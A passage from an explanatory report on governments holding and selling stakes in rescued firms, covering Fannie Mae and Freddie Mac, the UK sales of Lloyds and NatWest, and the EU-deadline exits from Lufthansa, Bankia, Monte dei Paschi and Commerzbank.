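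The White House has recently tried to use the firms to bring down mortgage rates. On January 8, 2026, President Trump posted a message implying that they would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds. Heavy buying raises the bonds' price and lowers their return, which should lower rates for borrowers. By the end of October, the firms' holdings had grown by only $57.6 billion, according to the housing economist Tom Lawler's tally in McBride (2026), *Lawler*. The gap between the returns on mortgage bonds and government bonds fell sharply the day after the post but later widened again. Buying the bonds also sets back an exit from government control, because the FHFA's rules require the firms to hold more capital against them. Fannie Mae lists its larger bond portfolio among the reasons its capital requirement rose in the first half of 2026.

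People suspected that officials would protect GM's share price, but at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the state took the profits and used the firms for its own purposes, which hurt the private shares. The firms did get one large favour, because the FHFA's capital rules do not bind them until conservatorship ends. A regulator would be unlikely to let a private insurer guarantee trillions of dollars of loans with so little capital. But much of the capital shortage exists because the Treasury took the profits that could have filled it.

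### Why leaving is hard

Under those rules, Fannie Mae would have needed $194 billion of capital at the end of June 2026, including safety buffers. It had a net worth of $116.5 billion, but the Treasury's senior shares account for $120.8 billion on its books and do not count as capital. By the regulator's measure, it was $208 billion short. At its current profit of about $16 billion a year, it would need about 13 years to close the gap. If the Treasury swapped its senior shares for ordinary ones, the $120.8 billion would count as capital and the gap would shrink to about $87 billion.

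Keeping profits does not help the other shareholders either. Since the firms began to keep them, the Treasury's claim has risen by a dollar for every dollar they add to their net worth. Fannie Mae's net worth grew by $3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the Treasury's claim on it was due to rise from $234.2 billion to $238.0 billion at the end of September. The claim exceeded the firm's net worth by about $121.5 billion both before and after the increase. The claim on Freddie Mac was due to reach $150.4 billion on the same day, bringing the total for the two firms to $388 billion.

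The Treasury's claim is probably larger than the value of the firms. In June, when Trump suggested they were worth a combined $1 trillion, analysts at the investment bank KBW kept their estimate at $200 billion to $250 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026). Suppose the firms are worth $225 billion. If the Treasury insists on its claim, it takes everything. If it cancels the claim and uses its warrants, the private owners of preference shares come first, with about $33 billion at face value. The Treasury then owns about four-fifths of the remaining $192 billion, which leaves a little under $40 billion for the private owners of ordinary shares. Almost any value in the private shares therefore depends on how much the Treasury gives up. GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) reports critics' fear that a sale could make billions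 for some of Trump's main supporters.

The warrants expire on September 7, 2028. The date puts less pressure on the government than it seems to, because the warrants are worth little while the senior claim ranks ahead of them. The Treasury could also exchange its senior shares for ordinary ones after that date if the FHFA, which acts for the firms, agreed.

Investors who buy the mortgage bonds accept low returns because they believe the government will pay if the firms cannot. The Treasury still has $254 billion of unused support committed to the two firms, and Freddie Mac calls its agreement with the Treasury critical to its solvency. The Real Deal's *Trump to privatize Fannie, Freddie* (2025) reported that Trump has promised to keep an implicit guarantee after a sale, while the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, wants an explicit one.

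### Plans to sell

Hopes of a share sale peaked in September 2025, when investors thought it could happen by the end of that year. By December the administration was pointing to the second quarter of 2026. By March the ordinary shares had fallen about 70% in six months (Bloomberg Law, *Fannie and Freddie Shares Tank as Doubt Swirls About Trump Plans*, 2026). In June Trump gave Pulte a second job, as acting director of national intelligence, and analysts expected further delay (Martinez, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*, 2026). Trump said that month that an offering was still under consideration (Wolak, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*, 2026).

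The push to privatize Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had collapsed by the middle of November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026). Both firms are profitable. Freddie Mac earned $3.2 billion in the third quarter, according to *Freddie Mac grows Q3 revenue despite single-family setbacks* (Kingsley, 2026). *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year* (Once, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae earned $4.2 billion, its best result in five quarters, but that its core capital was still $30 billion below zero at the end of September.

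A serious argument for keeping Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under government control is that borrowers get cheap, stable mortgages, which a botched sale could take away. If investors' doubts about the guarantee pushed rates up by a quarter of a point, a family borrowing $300,000 would pay roughly $750 more in the first year. Fortune's *Privatizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the wrong way* (2025) argues that a hasty offering would mostly enrich shareholders and would weaken the safeguards that have kept the market steady.

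The case against continued government control is that taxpayers stand behind $7.8 trillion of loans with a cushion of about $194 billion, or 2.5%, in firms that any president can now direct. Pulte argues that a sale would also get value out of the firms for taxpayers. The low rates probably come mostly from the government's guarantee rather than its control, since the firms borrowed cheaply under private owners before 2008. If so, the government could sell its shares, keep the guarantee and charge for it openly. An unwritten guarantee would bring back the old arrangement, in which shareholders took the profits and the public covered the losses.

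Whichever view is right, an administration that sold the firms would have to decide in public how much of a $388 billion claim to give up, and to whom. Keeping them requires no such decision, and the fee money arrives every quarter.

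## NatWest and Lloyds: selling rescued British banks

The British government has sold every share it took in the banks it rescued in 2008 and 2009. It sold its last shares in Lloyds Banking Group in May 2017, making a small gain overall. It sold the last of its stake in NatWest, formerly the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), in May 2025, almost 17 years after the rescue, and recovered about £10.5 billion less than it had put in.

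In late 2008 the Treasury bought £15 billion of ordinary shares in RBS and £5 billion of preference shares, which it swapped for ordinary shares the following April. In December 2009 it added £25.5 billion through "B shares", which carried a claim on profits but no votes. This kept the Treasury's share of the votes below 75%, so that RBS could stay on the London Stock Exchange and return to private owners quickly. The total was £45.5 billion, or 502p a share, for 84.4% of the bank's economic value, according to the National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017). The Treasury bought its 43% stake in Lloyds for £20.3 billion, or 73.6p a share.

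### UK Financial Investments

In November 2008 the Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to hold both stakes at arm's length. Its mandate was to manage the shares commercially, protect their value for taxpayers and work out how to sell them, with due regard to financial stability and competition. The banks' boards still set strategy. UKFI had 13 staff in late 2013, when RBS alone had more than 100,000.

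The Treasury owned the shares, had to approve every sale, and could order UKFI's board to follow a course of action or resign. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), UKFI's chairman, James Leigh-Pemberton, said that, as far as he knew, the Treasury had never given such an order. The committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, was sceptical. He pointed out that UKFI's annual report had once used the phrase "arm's length" eight times and now used it once, and he suggested that chancellors might find an arm's-length body convenient when explaining their decisions.

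A parliamentary commission had already proposed merging UKFI into the Treasury. Leigh-Pemberton's predecessor, Robin Budenberg, objected in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that a separate board could stand up to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, as the Chancellor's own officials could not. When MPs asked for examples, he said he had argued against deeper cuts to bonuses and had persuaded the Chancellor, George Osborne, to wait before selling RBS's American bank, Citizens. In 2018 UKFI's work passed to its parent company, UK Government Investments (UKGI), which the Treasury also owns.

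### Ways to sell a large stake

No other bank offered to buy either holding, so the Treasury had to sell on the stock market or to the banks themselves.

| Bank | Date | Method | Proceeds | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | Sept 2013 | Block sale | £3.2bn | 75p |
| Lloyds | March 2014 | Block sale | £4.2bn | 75.5p |
| Lloyds | Dec 2014 to mid-2016 | Trading plan | £9.2bn | 81.4p on average |
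| Lloyds | Oct 2016 to May 2017 | Trading plan | £4.2bn | 65p on average |
| RBS | Aug 2015 | Block sale | £2.1bn | 330p |
| RBS | June 2018 | Block sale | £2.5bn | about 270p |
| NatWest | May 2021 | Block sale | £1.1bn | about 190p |
| NatWest | March 2021 to Nov 2024 | Five buybacks | £5.8bn | about 185p to 380p |
| NatWest | Aug 2021 to May 2025 | Trading plan | £13.2bn | about 305p on average |

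The Lloyds prices come from the National Audit Office's *The return of Lloyds Banking Group to private ownership* (2018). The RBS and NatWest prices after 2015 are proceeds divided by the share counts that the minister responsible, Reynolds (2025), gave Parliament. She put the last buyback at £1.2 billion, but the table uses the £1 billion figure from the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*.

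In a block sale, which bankers call an accelerated bookbuild, investment banks collect orders from large investors after the market closes and fix a price within hours. RBS's first took place on 3 August 2015. UKFI announced it at 4:45pm, had enough orders within about 40 minutes, and stopped taking orders at 7:30pm. Investors wanted 2.4 times the shares on offer at 330p, but would not have bought them all at 335p. The price of 330p was 2.3% below that day's close, a discount worth about £50 million on 630 million shares. Lloyds's first block sale was at a 3% discount.

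UKFI planned these sales, but the Chancellor decided their final form and timing, as the National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Lloyds Banking Group* (2013) records. A block sale leaves him open to criticism because it has one date and one price, and the buyers may include hedge funds that sell at a profit the same week. He also had few dates to choose from, because UKFI could not legally sell while it held inside information about the bank, and the Treasury chose not to sell just before a Budget. These limits left four windows for a sale in the financial year 2015–16.

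A trading plan sells shares more slowly. The seller gives a stockbroker standing instructions, including a minimum price and a limit on volume, and the broker sells a few shares every day at the market price. UKGI's *NatWest Group* also calls this a "dribble out". The shares sell without a discount, and sales can continue in the periods before company results, when large shareholders normally don't trade. Ministers approve the plan once and don't decide each day's sales, so opponents have no single price to criticize.

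A trading plan is slow and exposes the state to a falling market. UKFI rejected one for RBS in 2015 because the state owned so much of the bank that only about 12 million shares changed hands each day. To avoid pushing the price down, UKFI would have sold at most 15% of that volume, or roughly £6 million a day. The government's holding was worth £31 billion, so the plan would have taken about 20 years. The block sale put more shares in private hands, and daily trading rose by half.

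Plans can also stall. The broker sold nothing for long stretches of the first Lloyds plan because the market price was below UKFI's minimum. Even so, the plans ranked near the top when the National Audit Office compared them with 680 million simulated ways of selling the same shares in four block sales at a 4% discount. That result depends on how Lloyds's shares moved in those years. In a steadily falling market, a quick block sale would have done better.

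In a directed buyback, the bank buys its own shares straight from the Treasury. Both sides must agree, and the bank must have capital to spare, which RBS lacked for most of its first decade under the state. The bank's shareholders also have to authorise such purchases. UKGI (2025) voted for every other resolution at that year's annual meeting but did not vote on the buyback authorisation, since it acted for the seller. The government says that it has sold only at market price since it took office in July 2024, which covers the last of the five buybacks. No hedge fund can profit from the deal, so a minister has less to defend. While the state owned most of the bank, a slightly wrong price mattered less because the state also owned most of the cash being spent. The March 2022 buyback ended the state's majority by cutting its stake to 48.1%, according to City AM's *Natwest returns to private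 ownership*.

Ministers have also repeatedly been attracted to selling shares to the general public. UKFI advised against doing so for Lloyds because it would require a large discount, long preparation and a date announced in advance. The previous government planned a public offer for NatWest anyway. Its successor cancelled it in 2024 and put the likely cost at hundreds of millions of pounds.

### The break-even price

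The government first sold Lloyds shares less than five years after buying them, when the price had just passed the 73.6p it had paid. It held its RBS shares for 6.8 years before selling any, and from 2011 they traded well below the 502p it had paid.

UKFI had other reasons to wait. Parliament and two commissions were rewriting the rules for banks until 2013. RBS was shrinking, losing money and facing large fines of unknown size. UKFI also knew about the bank's new strategy before the market did, which barred it from selling. When RBS published that strategy in February 2014, nearly 60% of analysts were telling clients to sell their shares in the bank.

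The steps the government took before selling suggest that the purchase price was an obstacle too. In May 2015 UKFI's officials concluded that taxpayers would probably never recover the full cost, but argued that this was no reason to keep the shares. Rather than act on that advice alone, the Treasury paid the investment bank Rothschild £50,000 after that month's general election to study, among other things, whether the government would get its money back. Osborne also asked the governor of the Bank of England for an opinion. The National Audit Office thought Rothschild's work appeared to duplicate UKFI's. The study was probably useful politically, because it gave Osborne outside support for selling at a loss. He announced the sale in June and said that the price paid in 2008 and 2009 was not relevant. As with General Motors, the government sold below its break-even price only after an election.

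Osborne's argument was sound. The £45.5 billion was already spent, so the only question was whether the shares were worth more to the government than buyers would pay. Holding out for 502p when the market offered 330p meant betting public money on a rise of about 50%. Waiting was also expensive. Including interest at 3.7% a year on the money the government had borrowed, the National Audit Office put the break-even price at 625p in 2015, and another year of waiting would have added about 23p.

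But he had not applied the same rule to Lloyds, where the auditors noted that the purchase price had been treated as relevant. In practice, past cost mattered when the government could recover it. The government sold its first Lloyds shares above cost, which lowered the price it needed for the rest, the reverse of what happened at General Motors. By October 2016 the Treasury needed only about 57p a share on the last 6.5 billion shares to break even, before counting dividends. It could sell them at an average of 65p, well under what it had paid, and still report an overall gain of £900 million.

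Ministers cared about the purchase price because it is the figure people remember, and UKFI encouraged them. Leigh-Pemberton described its work to MPs as getting "the taxpayers' money back". When the auditors added interest to the loss on the 2015 sale, it rose from £1.1 billion to £1.9 billion, and IBTimes UK ran the headline *Loss on Government's RBS stake sale almost doubles to £1.9bn*. Yet the auditors had called that sale value for money. They judge whether UKFI prepared well, picked a sensible moment and got a fair price, and they treat the loss as part of the cost of preventing a banking collapse. They do not assess whether the government should have been selling at all. *Royal Bank of Scotland* (2018), in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that when peers challenged the second RBS sale, at a much lower price, Lord Bates cited the auditors' praise for the first.

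The auditors' one serious complaint was that UKFI and its advisers lowered their estimates of the shares' value by assuming that the banks would pay for misconduct indefinitely. At Lloyds the assumed cost was £908 million a year, and without it most of the sales would have fallen outside UKFI's own core range of fair value. Lower estimates make any sale easier to approve. RBS later set aside even more for misconduct than UKFI had assumed, so the pessimism was justified there.

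The government's published results leave out interest, although the auditors asked the Treasury in 2013 to include it. With interest, the £900 million gain on Lloyds becomes a shortfall of between £3.2 billion and £5.9 billion. The official loss on NatWest also looks smaller than it might because the £35 billion of receipts includes £3.8 billion in fees that RBS paid the Treasury for taking other risks, namely insuring bad loans and promising extra capital. The shares and a special dividend right attached to the rescue brought in £31.2 billion, £14.3 billion less than the government put in.

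Waiting did not obviously raise more money. In July 2015 the government's RBS shares had a market value of £31 billion. Over the next ten years it collected £24.8 billion from selling them and £4.9 billion in dividends, which was slightly less in total and came much later. However, it could never have sold everything at the July 2015 price. The break-even price explains little of the delay after 2015, because Osborne had already accepted a loss. His successor suspended sales in November 2016 until RBS had dealt with its old problems, and the average share price in early 2017 was 234p. The last stage went quickly because bank shares were rising, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Fully Divests Its NatWest Stake, 17 Years After Bailout* (2025).

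### How the government treated the banks

The best-documented intervention is the departure of RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, in June 2013. The board said it wanted a new leader for a sale that could take years, and that Hester could not commit himself indefinitely, the South China Morning Post reported. Hester said he would have been willing to see the privatisation through, according to Channel 4 News' *RBS CEO Stephen Hester to step down* (2013). Budenberg told MPs that UKFI had wanted the change made sooner rather than later, that it had spoken to the bank's chairman and then to the Treasury, and that its advice was important in speeding up the decision. The next day Osborne (2013) told Parliament that RBS should now focus on being a British bank that gave more support to the British economy. Euromoney's *Osborne reveals strategy disagreements with Hester and team* reports that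 some insiders thought the bank had just settled its strategy.

Any majority shareholder may want a new chief executive, so the pressure alone does not show that politics overrode business. The regulator, too, had advised RBS to shrink its investment bank, and the shares briefly passed 400p in December 2014 under Hester's successor.

Pay is a clearer case of the minister's view prevailing over commercial advice from UKFI, the arm's-length holder of the state's shares. In 2014 banks needed shareholder approval to pay bonuses above one year's salary, up to a limit of twice salary. UKFI recommended letting RBS's shareholders vote on the higher limit because bonuses, unlike salaries, can be cut or clawed back. RBS warned that it might lose staff. After discussions with Osborne, UKFI and the bank dropped the vote to avoid a public row. UKFI had reason to fear one, since The Herald reported that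 it had already admitted misjudging the reaction to a £1 million bonus for Hester. By that October, Leigh-Pemberton could find no material damage to the bank.

Ministers also wanted the banks to lend more to small firms. The bonus of Lloyds's chief executive, António Horta-Osório, included a target for this lending, which the press credited to Osborne. Budenberg would not say whose idea it was, only that it did not conflict with the bank's interests. The pressure achieved little at RBS. In 2013 an independent review by Sir Andrew Large found that the bank had intended to lend more to small firms but failed to, partly because it was also repairing its own finances. The two banks were the first to join Help to Buy, the government's mortgage guarantee scheme. Budenberg said they had volunteered, as one would expect of firms that want to please their largest shareholder. Horta-Osório also had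 a say in the scheme's design, which might count as a small favour in return.

The case that looks most like government favouritism concerns RBS's branches. The European Commission approved the rescue on condition that RBS sell a part of its business, which became known as Williams & Glyn, to give customers more choice. RBS struggled to sell it, and by 2017 the uncertainty was helping to hold down the share price. The Treasury, which wanted to sell its RBS shares, was by then looking with the EU for an alternative, and the Commission eventually let RBS pay for measures to help smaller rivals instead. The bank's main owner therefore helped it escape an obligation meant to strengthen its competitors. However, the Treasury had to take part in the talks whatever its motives, because it had provided the aid, and the condition was a burden that banks without state aid did not carry.

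Regulators did not visibly protect RBS. British authorities fined it £87.5 million and American authorities fined it $475 million for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In 2016 the Bank of England's stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a severe recession, found weaknesses in the capital of RBS, Barclays and Standard Chartered. The auditors list that result among the reasons RBS's shares stayed below the 2015 sale price. UKFI treated the fines as money taken from taxpayers, and it pressed RBS and Lloyds to recover as much as they could from staff bonuses.

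## Lufthansa, Bankia and Monte dei Paschi: stakes with an exit deadline

Britain had no deadline for selling its NatWest shares and took almost 17 years to do it. Germany, Spain and Italy each had a deadline for selling the shares they bought in the airline Lufthansa, the bank Bankia and the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena (MPS). Germany sold its last Lufthansa shares more than a year early. Italy missed its deadline and still held 4.86% of MPS at the start of December 2026. Spain has moved its deadline five times.

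### Why European rescues carry conditions

The EU treaties forbid governments to give firms aid that distorts competition between member states unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves it. If a government pays aid without approval, or breaks the terms of the approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money from the firm with interest. Buying shares counts as aid when the government accepts terms that a private investor would refuse, as it nearly always does in a rescue. The Commission can then approve the purchase on condition that the government commits to selling the shares.

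A strategic stake can fall outside this control. The European Commission's *Amendment to the Temporary Framework for State aid measures* (2020) reiterates that the treaty is neutral between public and private ownership. A government that buys existing shares at market price, or invests on the same terms as private shareholders, normally gives no aid. A European government could therefore buy a tenth of a healthy chipmaker on the stock market and keep it indefinitely.

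### The pandemic rules of 2020

The Commission adopted that document on 8 May 2020 to govern rescues of firms other than banks during the pandemic. A firm qualified only if it would otherwise fail or struggle to keep operating, could not raise money on affordable terms, and was not already in difficulty at the end of 2019. The government could pay no more per share than the average price over the previous 15 days, and could not leave the firm with more capital than it had before the pandemic.

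The rules then made the state's presence more expensive over time through what the Commission called a step-up. If a government had not sold at least 40% of its shares four years after buying them, its return had to rise by at least a tenth. If it still held any after six years, its return had to rise again. In the Commission's example, a state that owns 40% of a firm receives extra shares that raise its stake to 44% after four years and 48% after six. The other shareholders' combined stake falls from 60% to 52%, and the firm gets no new money for the extra shares.

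The firm could buy the state out at any time, for the market price or for the original investment plus interest, whichever was higher. For a large firm, the interest rate started at 4.5 percentage points above the one-year interbank rate and reached 9 points above it in the sixth year. If the interbank rate stayed at zero and the interest compounded, a large firm that had received €100 million would have to pay at least €133 million after five years and €158 million after seven.

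Other terms applied from the first day. Until the firm had repaid everything, it could not pay dividends or buy back shares, except from the state. Until it had repaid three quarters, it could not buy more than 10% of a competitor, and its managers could receive no bonuses and no more than their 2019 basic pay. If the state had supplied more than a quarter of a large firm's equity, the firm had a year to produce a repayment schedule, unless the state's share fell below that level first. If the state's share was still 15% or more after six years, the government had to send the Commission a restructuring plan for approval.

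Most of this pressure falls on the firm's shareholders and managers. The step-up also pays the government more for staying, as a rising dividend on preference shares does. Only the restructuring plan puts a burden on ministers, and it does not oblige them to sell by a set date. In *State Aid to Mitigate the Economic Downturn Triggered by the COVID-19 Pandemic*, written for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Harta (2020) judged that the benefits of the aid outweighed the harm to competition because of the strict conditions.

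### Lufthansa

Germany set up an Economic Stabilisation Fund in spring 2020 with €600 billion, including €100 billion for buying stakes in companies, according to Telos' *Post Covid-19 economy*. Its best-known rescue was Lufthansa, which received a package worth up to €9 billion. Up to €3 billion of that was a loan, and up to €5.7 billion took the form of "silent participations", which pay interest like a bond but absorb losses like shares and carry no votes. The fund also bought 20% of the ordinary shares for €306 million, or €2.56 a share, when the market price was around €9.

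Several terms gave Lufthansa reasons to want the state out. Interest on the silent participations started at 4% and was due to rise to 9.5% by 2027. Lufthansa could not pay dividends or management bonuses. The limit on buying competitors was also an obstacle, because Lufthansa wanted ITA Airways, the successor to the failed Italian carrier Alitalia. In autumn 2021 Lufthansa raised about €2.1 billion by selling new shares, and by 12 November it had repaid the loan and the silent participations. About ten weeks later it announced its interest in ITA.

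The fund had also accepted a deadline, promising to sell its shares by the end of 2023 if Lufthansa had repaid the silent participations and the share price had reached €2.56 plus 12% a year. The 2021 share sale brought the deadline forward to October 2023. Repaying early therefore let Lufthansa start the period within which the state had to sell.

The fund began selling small amounts on the stock market in August 2021. It sold its last 6.2% in a single block on 13 September 2022, at about €6.10 a share, when the minimum price was roughly €3.30. It received €1.07 billion in all, a gain of about €760 million. The timing of the sales contributed little to that gain, because the fund's shares were already worth about €1.08 billion, at €9 each, on the day it bought them. The profit was roughly the discount that the other shareholders gave it in 2020.

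Two rival airlines, Ryanair and Condor, sued, and in May 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's approval of the rescue. The court found errors including the Commission's failure to require a step-up for the shares or something that worked like one. The state's exit from Lufthansa, the quickest in this group, therefore happened without the mechanism the Commission had designed to bring exits about. The interest on the silent participations and the bans on dividends, bonuses and acquisitions gave Lufthansa reason to end the state's stake, and a recovery in air travel let it raise the money.

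German ministers took Lufthansa's side against its competitors in May 2020, when they resisted the Commission's demand that the airline give up take-off and landing slots. The two sides settled on up to 24 slots a day at each of its hubs, Frankfurt and Munich. The fund did not yet own any Lufthansa shares, so ownership cannot explain the ministers' support.

### Bankia

Seven Spanish savings banks merged to form Bankia in 2010. The state took it over in May 2012 and put about €22.4 billion into the bank and its parent. A Spanish law passed that November gave the state's bank-rescue fund, the FROB, five years, until the end of 2017, to sell its shares.

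The FROB sold 7.5% of Bankia in February 2014 for €1.3 billion and 7% in December 2017 for €818 million. Between the two sales, in December 2016, the government issued a decree that moved the exit deadline to the end of 2019 and allowed ministers to extend it again. They have since done so four times, to December 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2027. Each time they gave much the same reason, that bank shares were cheap and waiting would let the state recover more of its aid. In March 2021 Bankia merged into its larger rival CaixaBank, which left the FROB with about 16% of the combined bank. By 2025 the holding had risen to about 18%, as CaixaBank bought back and cancelled other investors' shares.

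For years the justification looked wrong. The FROB sold Bankia shares at about €6.04 in 2014 and €4.06 in 2017, adjusted for a later share consolidation, and the merger terms announced in September 2020 valued each share at about €1.41. Then interest rates rose and European banks recovered. The FROB's 1.3 billion CaixaBank shares were worth roughly €3.4 billion at the merger and more than €10 billion by the autumn of 2025. Compared with selling everything at the 2017 price, waiting left the state worse off for about seven years and better off after that, which ministers could not have known in 2016.

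### Monte dei Paschi di Siena

EU law on failing banks normally makes shareholders and creditors bear losses before taxpayers do. An exception lets a government put capital into a solvent bank as a precaution, if the support is temporary. Italy used this exception in 2017, when it spent €5.4 billion on Monte dei Paschi, took 68% of the shares, and promised the European Commission that it would sell the stake by the end of 2021.

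In the summer of 2021 the Treasury opened talks with UniCredit, Italy's second-largest bank. The talks collapsed in October, mainly over how much new capital the state would add before handing MPS over. Press reports put UniCredit's request at around €7 billion. Italy then needed the Commission's consent to keep its stake longer, and got it in 2022 in return for further restructuring. That autumn MPS raised €2.5 billion, including €1.6 billion from the state, and more than 4,000 employees took early retirement.

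Selling became possible once higher interest rates had made the bank profitable.

| Date | Part of MPS sold | Price per share | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 25% | €2.92 | €0.92bn |
| March 2024 | 12.5% | €4.15 | €0.65bn |
| November 2024 | 15% | €5.79 | €1.1bn |

These sales left the Treasury with 11.7% of MPS. Its stake fell to 4.86% in 2025 without another sale, because MPS issued new shares to buy the investment bank Mediobanca. In June 2026 the remaining shares were worth about €1.6 billion, according to *Giorgetti* (Managò, 2026). Together with the sale proceeds, that makes about €4.3 billion before dividends, compared with the €7 billion the state put in.

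The Commission did not publish the new deadline. Press reports put it at the end of 2024 and said that Italy would meet it by cutting its stake below 20%. Italy did so, but the reported terms did not require it to sell the rest. In June 2026 Giancarlo Giorgetti, the finance minister, told senators that he would time the sale to raise the most money. By August he was also waiting because Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank, had bid for MPS. He had planned a block sale but did not want to interfere with the bid, he said in remarks carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mps*. Libero 24x7's *MPS, rumors* relayed a Reuters report that the Treasury would hold its shares at least until the offer closed.

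### What makes a deadline bind

No outside body enforced Spain's deadline. The government could postpone it at an ordinary cabinet meeting, and ministers faced no penalty for doing so. The proposal in the Telos article has the same weakness. It would put crisis stakes into a state fund with an expiry date, so that the shares must eventually return to private owners, but the parliament that set the date could also extend it.

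Italy had to negotiate with the Commission for an extension, which brought job cuts at MPS and cost the Treasury another €1.6 billion. But the Commission's heaviest sanction, ordering MPS to repay the aid, was not very credible. In 2021 it would have brought down the bank that the aid had saved, as all the negotiators knew. The Commission could therefore attach conditions to a delay but was unlikely to prevent one.

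Lufthansa's terms penalized its shareholders and managers every year, and they could end the penalties by repaying, so nobody had to threaten them as the deadline approached. Such terms work only when the firm is healthy enough to raise the money. MPS was not in 2021, and a step-up would not have found it a buyer. Italy's IRI had the same problem in the 1930s, when it could not sell its steel and shipping firms.

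The objection to a hard deadline is that it wastes public money, because a buyer who knows the state must sell by December can wait until November and offer less. When UniCredit was negotiating for Monte dei Paschi, the Italian government had about ten weeks left to sell. By missing the deadline, Italy avoided paying about €7 billion to get rid of the bank. It put in €1.6 billion instead and later sold most of its shares at rising prices.

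Even the later sales look cheap in hindsight. The Treasury sold about 660 million shares in 2023 and 2024 for €2.7 billion. At the early August 2026 price of about €11.80, they would have been worth €7.8 billion. Some of that rise came after private investors took control of the bank and it bought Mediobanca, and some came from Intesa's bid, so the state would not necessarily have gained as much by keeping its shares. Waiting for a better price was also risky, as it had been at RBS, and at Bankia waiting went badly for years.

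Germany's deal with Lufthansa answers part of the objection by combining the deadline with a minimum price. If the shares had stayed below that price, the state could have kept them. Such a floor works when the state has bought cheaply. Britain paid 502p a share for RBS, and a floor at that price would have ruled out every block sale and buyback, which took place at about 185p to 380p.

The OECD's *The COVID-19 crisis and state ownership in the economy* (2020) advised governments buying stakes to state their reasons, set clear conditions for leaving, schedule a review from the start and have independent advisers value the shares. It warned that "strategic importance" is a poorly defined reason, and that a government relying on it should explain exactly what is strategic about the firm. Germany and Norway already report regularly to their parliaments on state holdings. A review of this kind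 is not binding, but it makes a minister publicly explain each delay in selling.

How much a delay costs also depends on how well the state behaves as an owner. OECD economists compared state-owned and private airlines and carmakers between 2010 and 2017. The state-owned firms earned lower returns on equity on average, but they did about as well as private ones in countries with strong rules against political interference. The evidence is thin, since only about 4% of the 3,505 observations came from state-owned firms and the finding about strong rules disappeared when the economists used only consolidated accounts. They also noted that governments often take over firms that are already failing, which would lower the average return regardless of who ran them.

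### Italy and the bank mergers of 2025 and 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that the Italian government wanted to build a large banking group around MPS while the Treasury was selling its stake, and that Banco BPM, another Italian bank, was seen as a possible partner. Banco BPM had bought 5% of MPS in the Treasury's November 2024 sale. Later that month UniCredit made an unsolicited offer for Banco BPM, which threatened the plan.

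The government responded with its "golden power", a legal power to block deals in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them. Unlike a golden share, it does not require the state to own a stake. The government's decree of 18 April 2025 required UniCredit, if it completed the purchase, to leave Russia and keep the Italian investments of Banco BPM's asset manager, Anima, unchanged, among other conditions. In July an Italian court upheld those two conditions but struck down parts of the decree. UniCredit withdrew its offer that month.

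In July 2025 the Commission sent Italy a letter about the decree, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU calls on Italy to review decree on Unicredit* reported. Its preliminary conclusion was that Italy had breached Article 21 of the EU's merger rules, under which the Commission alone judges the competition effects of large mergers and governments may step in only to protect other legitimate interests, such as public security. In November it opened a second case, against the golden-power law as a whole. It argued that the law allowed interventions on economic grounds, which restrict the free movement of capital, and that it overlapped with the European Central Bank's powers, according to Eunews (2025). Giorgetti had already replied that financial security was a national matter, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Italy amended the law in January 2026, a change that D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro, of the law firm Linklaters,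 attribute to the Commission's case.

The government's plan for a third large Italian bank explains the decree better than its financial interest in MPS does. The decree burdened a rival's bid for the bank the Treasury had in mind as a partner for MPS, but the Treasury's 11.7% stake in MPS was then worth roughly €1 billion, a small sum for a government to risk a fight with Brussels over. The government could also have issued the same decree without owning any shares. The stake had helped the plan earlier, when the Treasury could choose who bought MPS shares and placed a block with Banco BPM.

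Intesa's €34.5 billion bid for MPS made the Treasury a shareholder in a takeover target. Giorgetti declared himself neutral in June 2026 and said that, in principle, the golden power could apply to Intesa too. In September his undersecretary, Federico Freni, called the bid intelligent, according to il Giornale's *Freni* (2026). Italy's competition authority cleared it at the start of December on condition that Intesa sell many MPS branches and protect the independence of the insurer Generali, according to Euronews' *Italian antitrust clears Intesa Sanpaolo's takeover of Monte dei Paschi* (2026). MPS shareholders have until 22 January 2027 to accept, according to The News International's *Italy’s Intesa wins antitrust approval for Monte dei Paschi takeover* (2026). The bid values the Treasury's shares at about €1.7 billion.

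On 30 November 2026 the Commission said it was ready to take enforcement action against obstacles to bank mergers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*, both of the Commission's cases against Italy were still open the next day, more than 16 months after UniCredit had given up.

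## Commerzbank and Chantiers de l'Atlantique: stakes used against foreign buyers

While Italy was obstructing UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, UniCredit was also pursuing Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, against the German government's wishes. The government still owned about an eighth of Commerzbank, which it had rescued in the financial crisis. It began selling its stake in September 2024 but stopped within days to help the bank stay independent. France had gone further in 2017, when it nationalised the shipyard Chantiers de l'Atlantique to stop the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri from gaining a majority. Both governments had described their holdings as temporary.

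### The rescue and the first sale

In 2008 and 2009 Germany's Financial Market Stabilisation Fund put €18.2 billion into Commerzbank, mostly as silent participations, the non-voting instrument that Lufthansa later received. The fund's stake in the ordinary shares peaked at 25.1%, just above the 25% threshold for blocking major decisions at a German company. The bank repaid €13.15 billion in 2011 and 2013. It also issued new shares that the fund did not buy, which reduced the state's stake to 16.49%.

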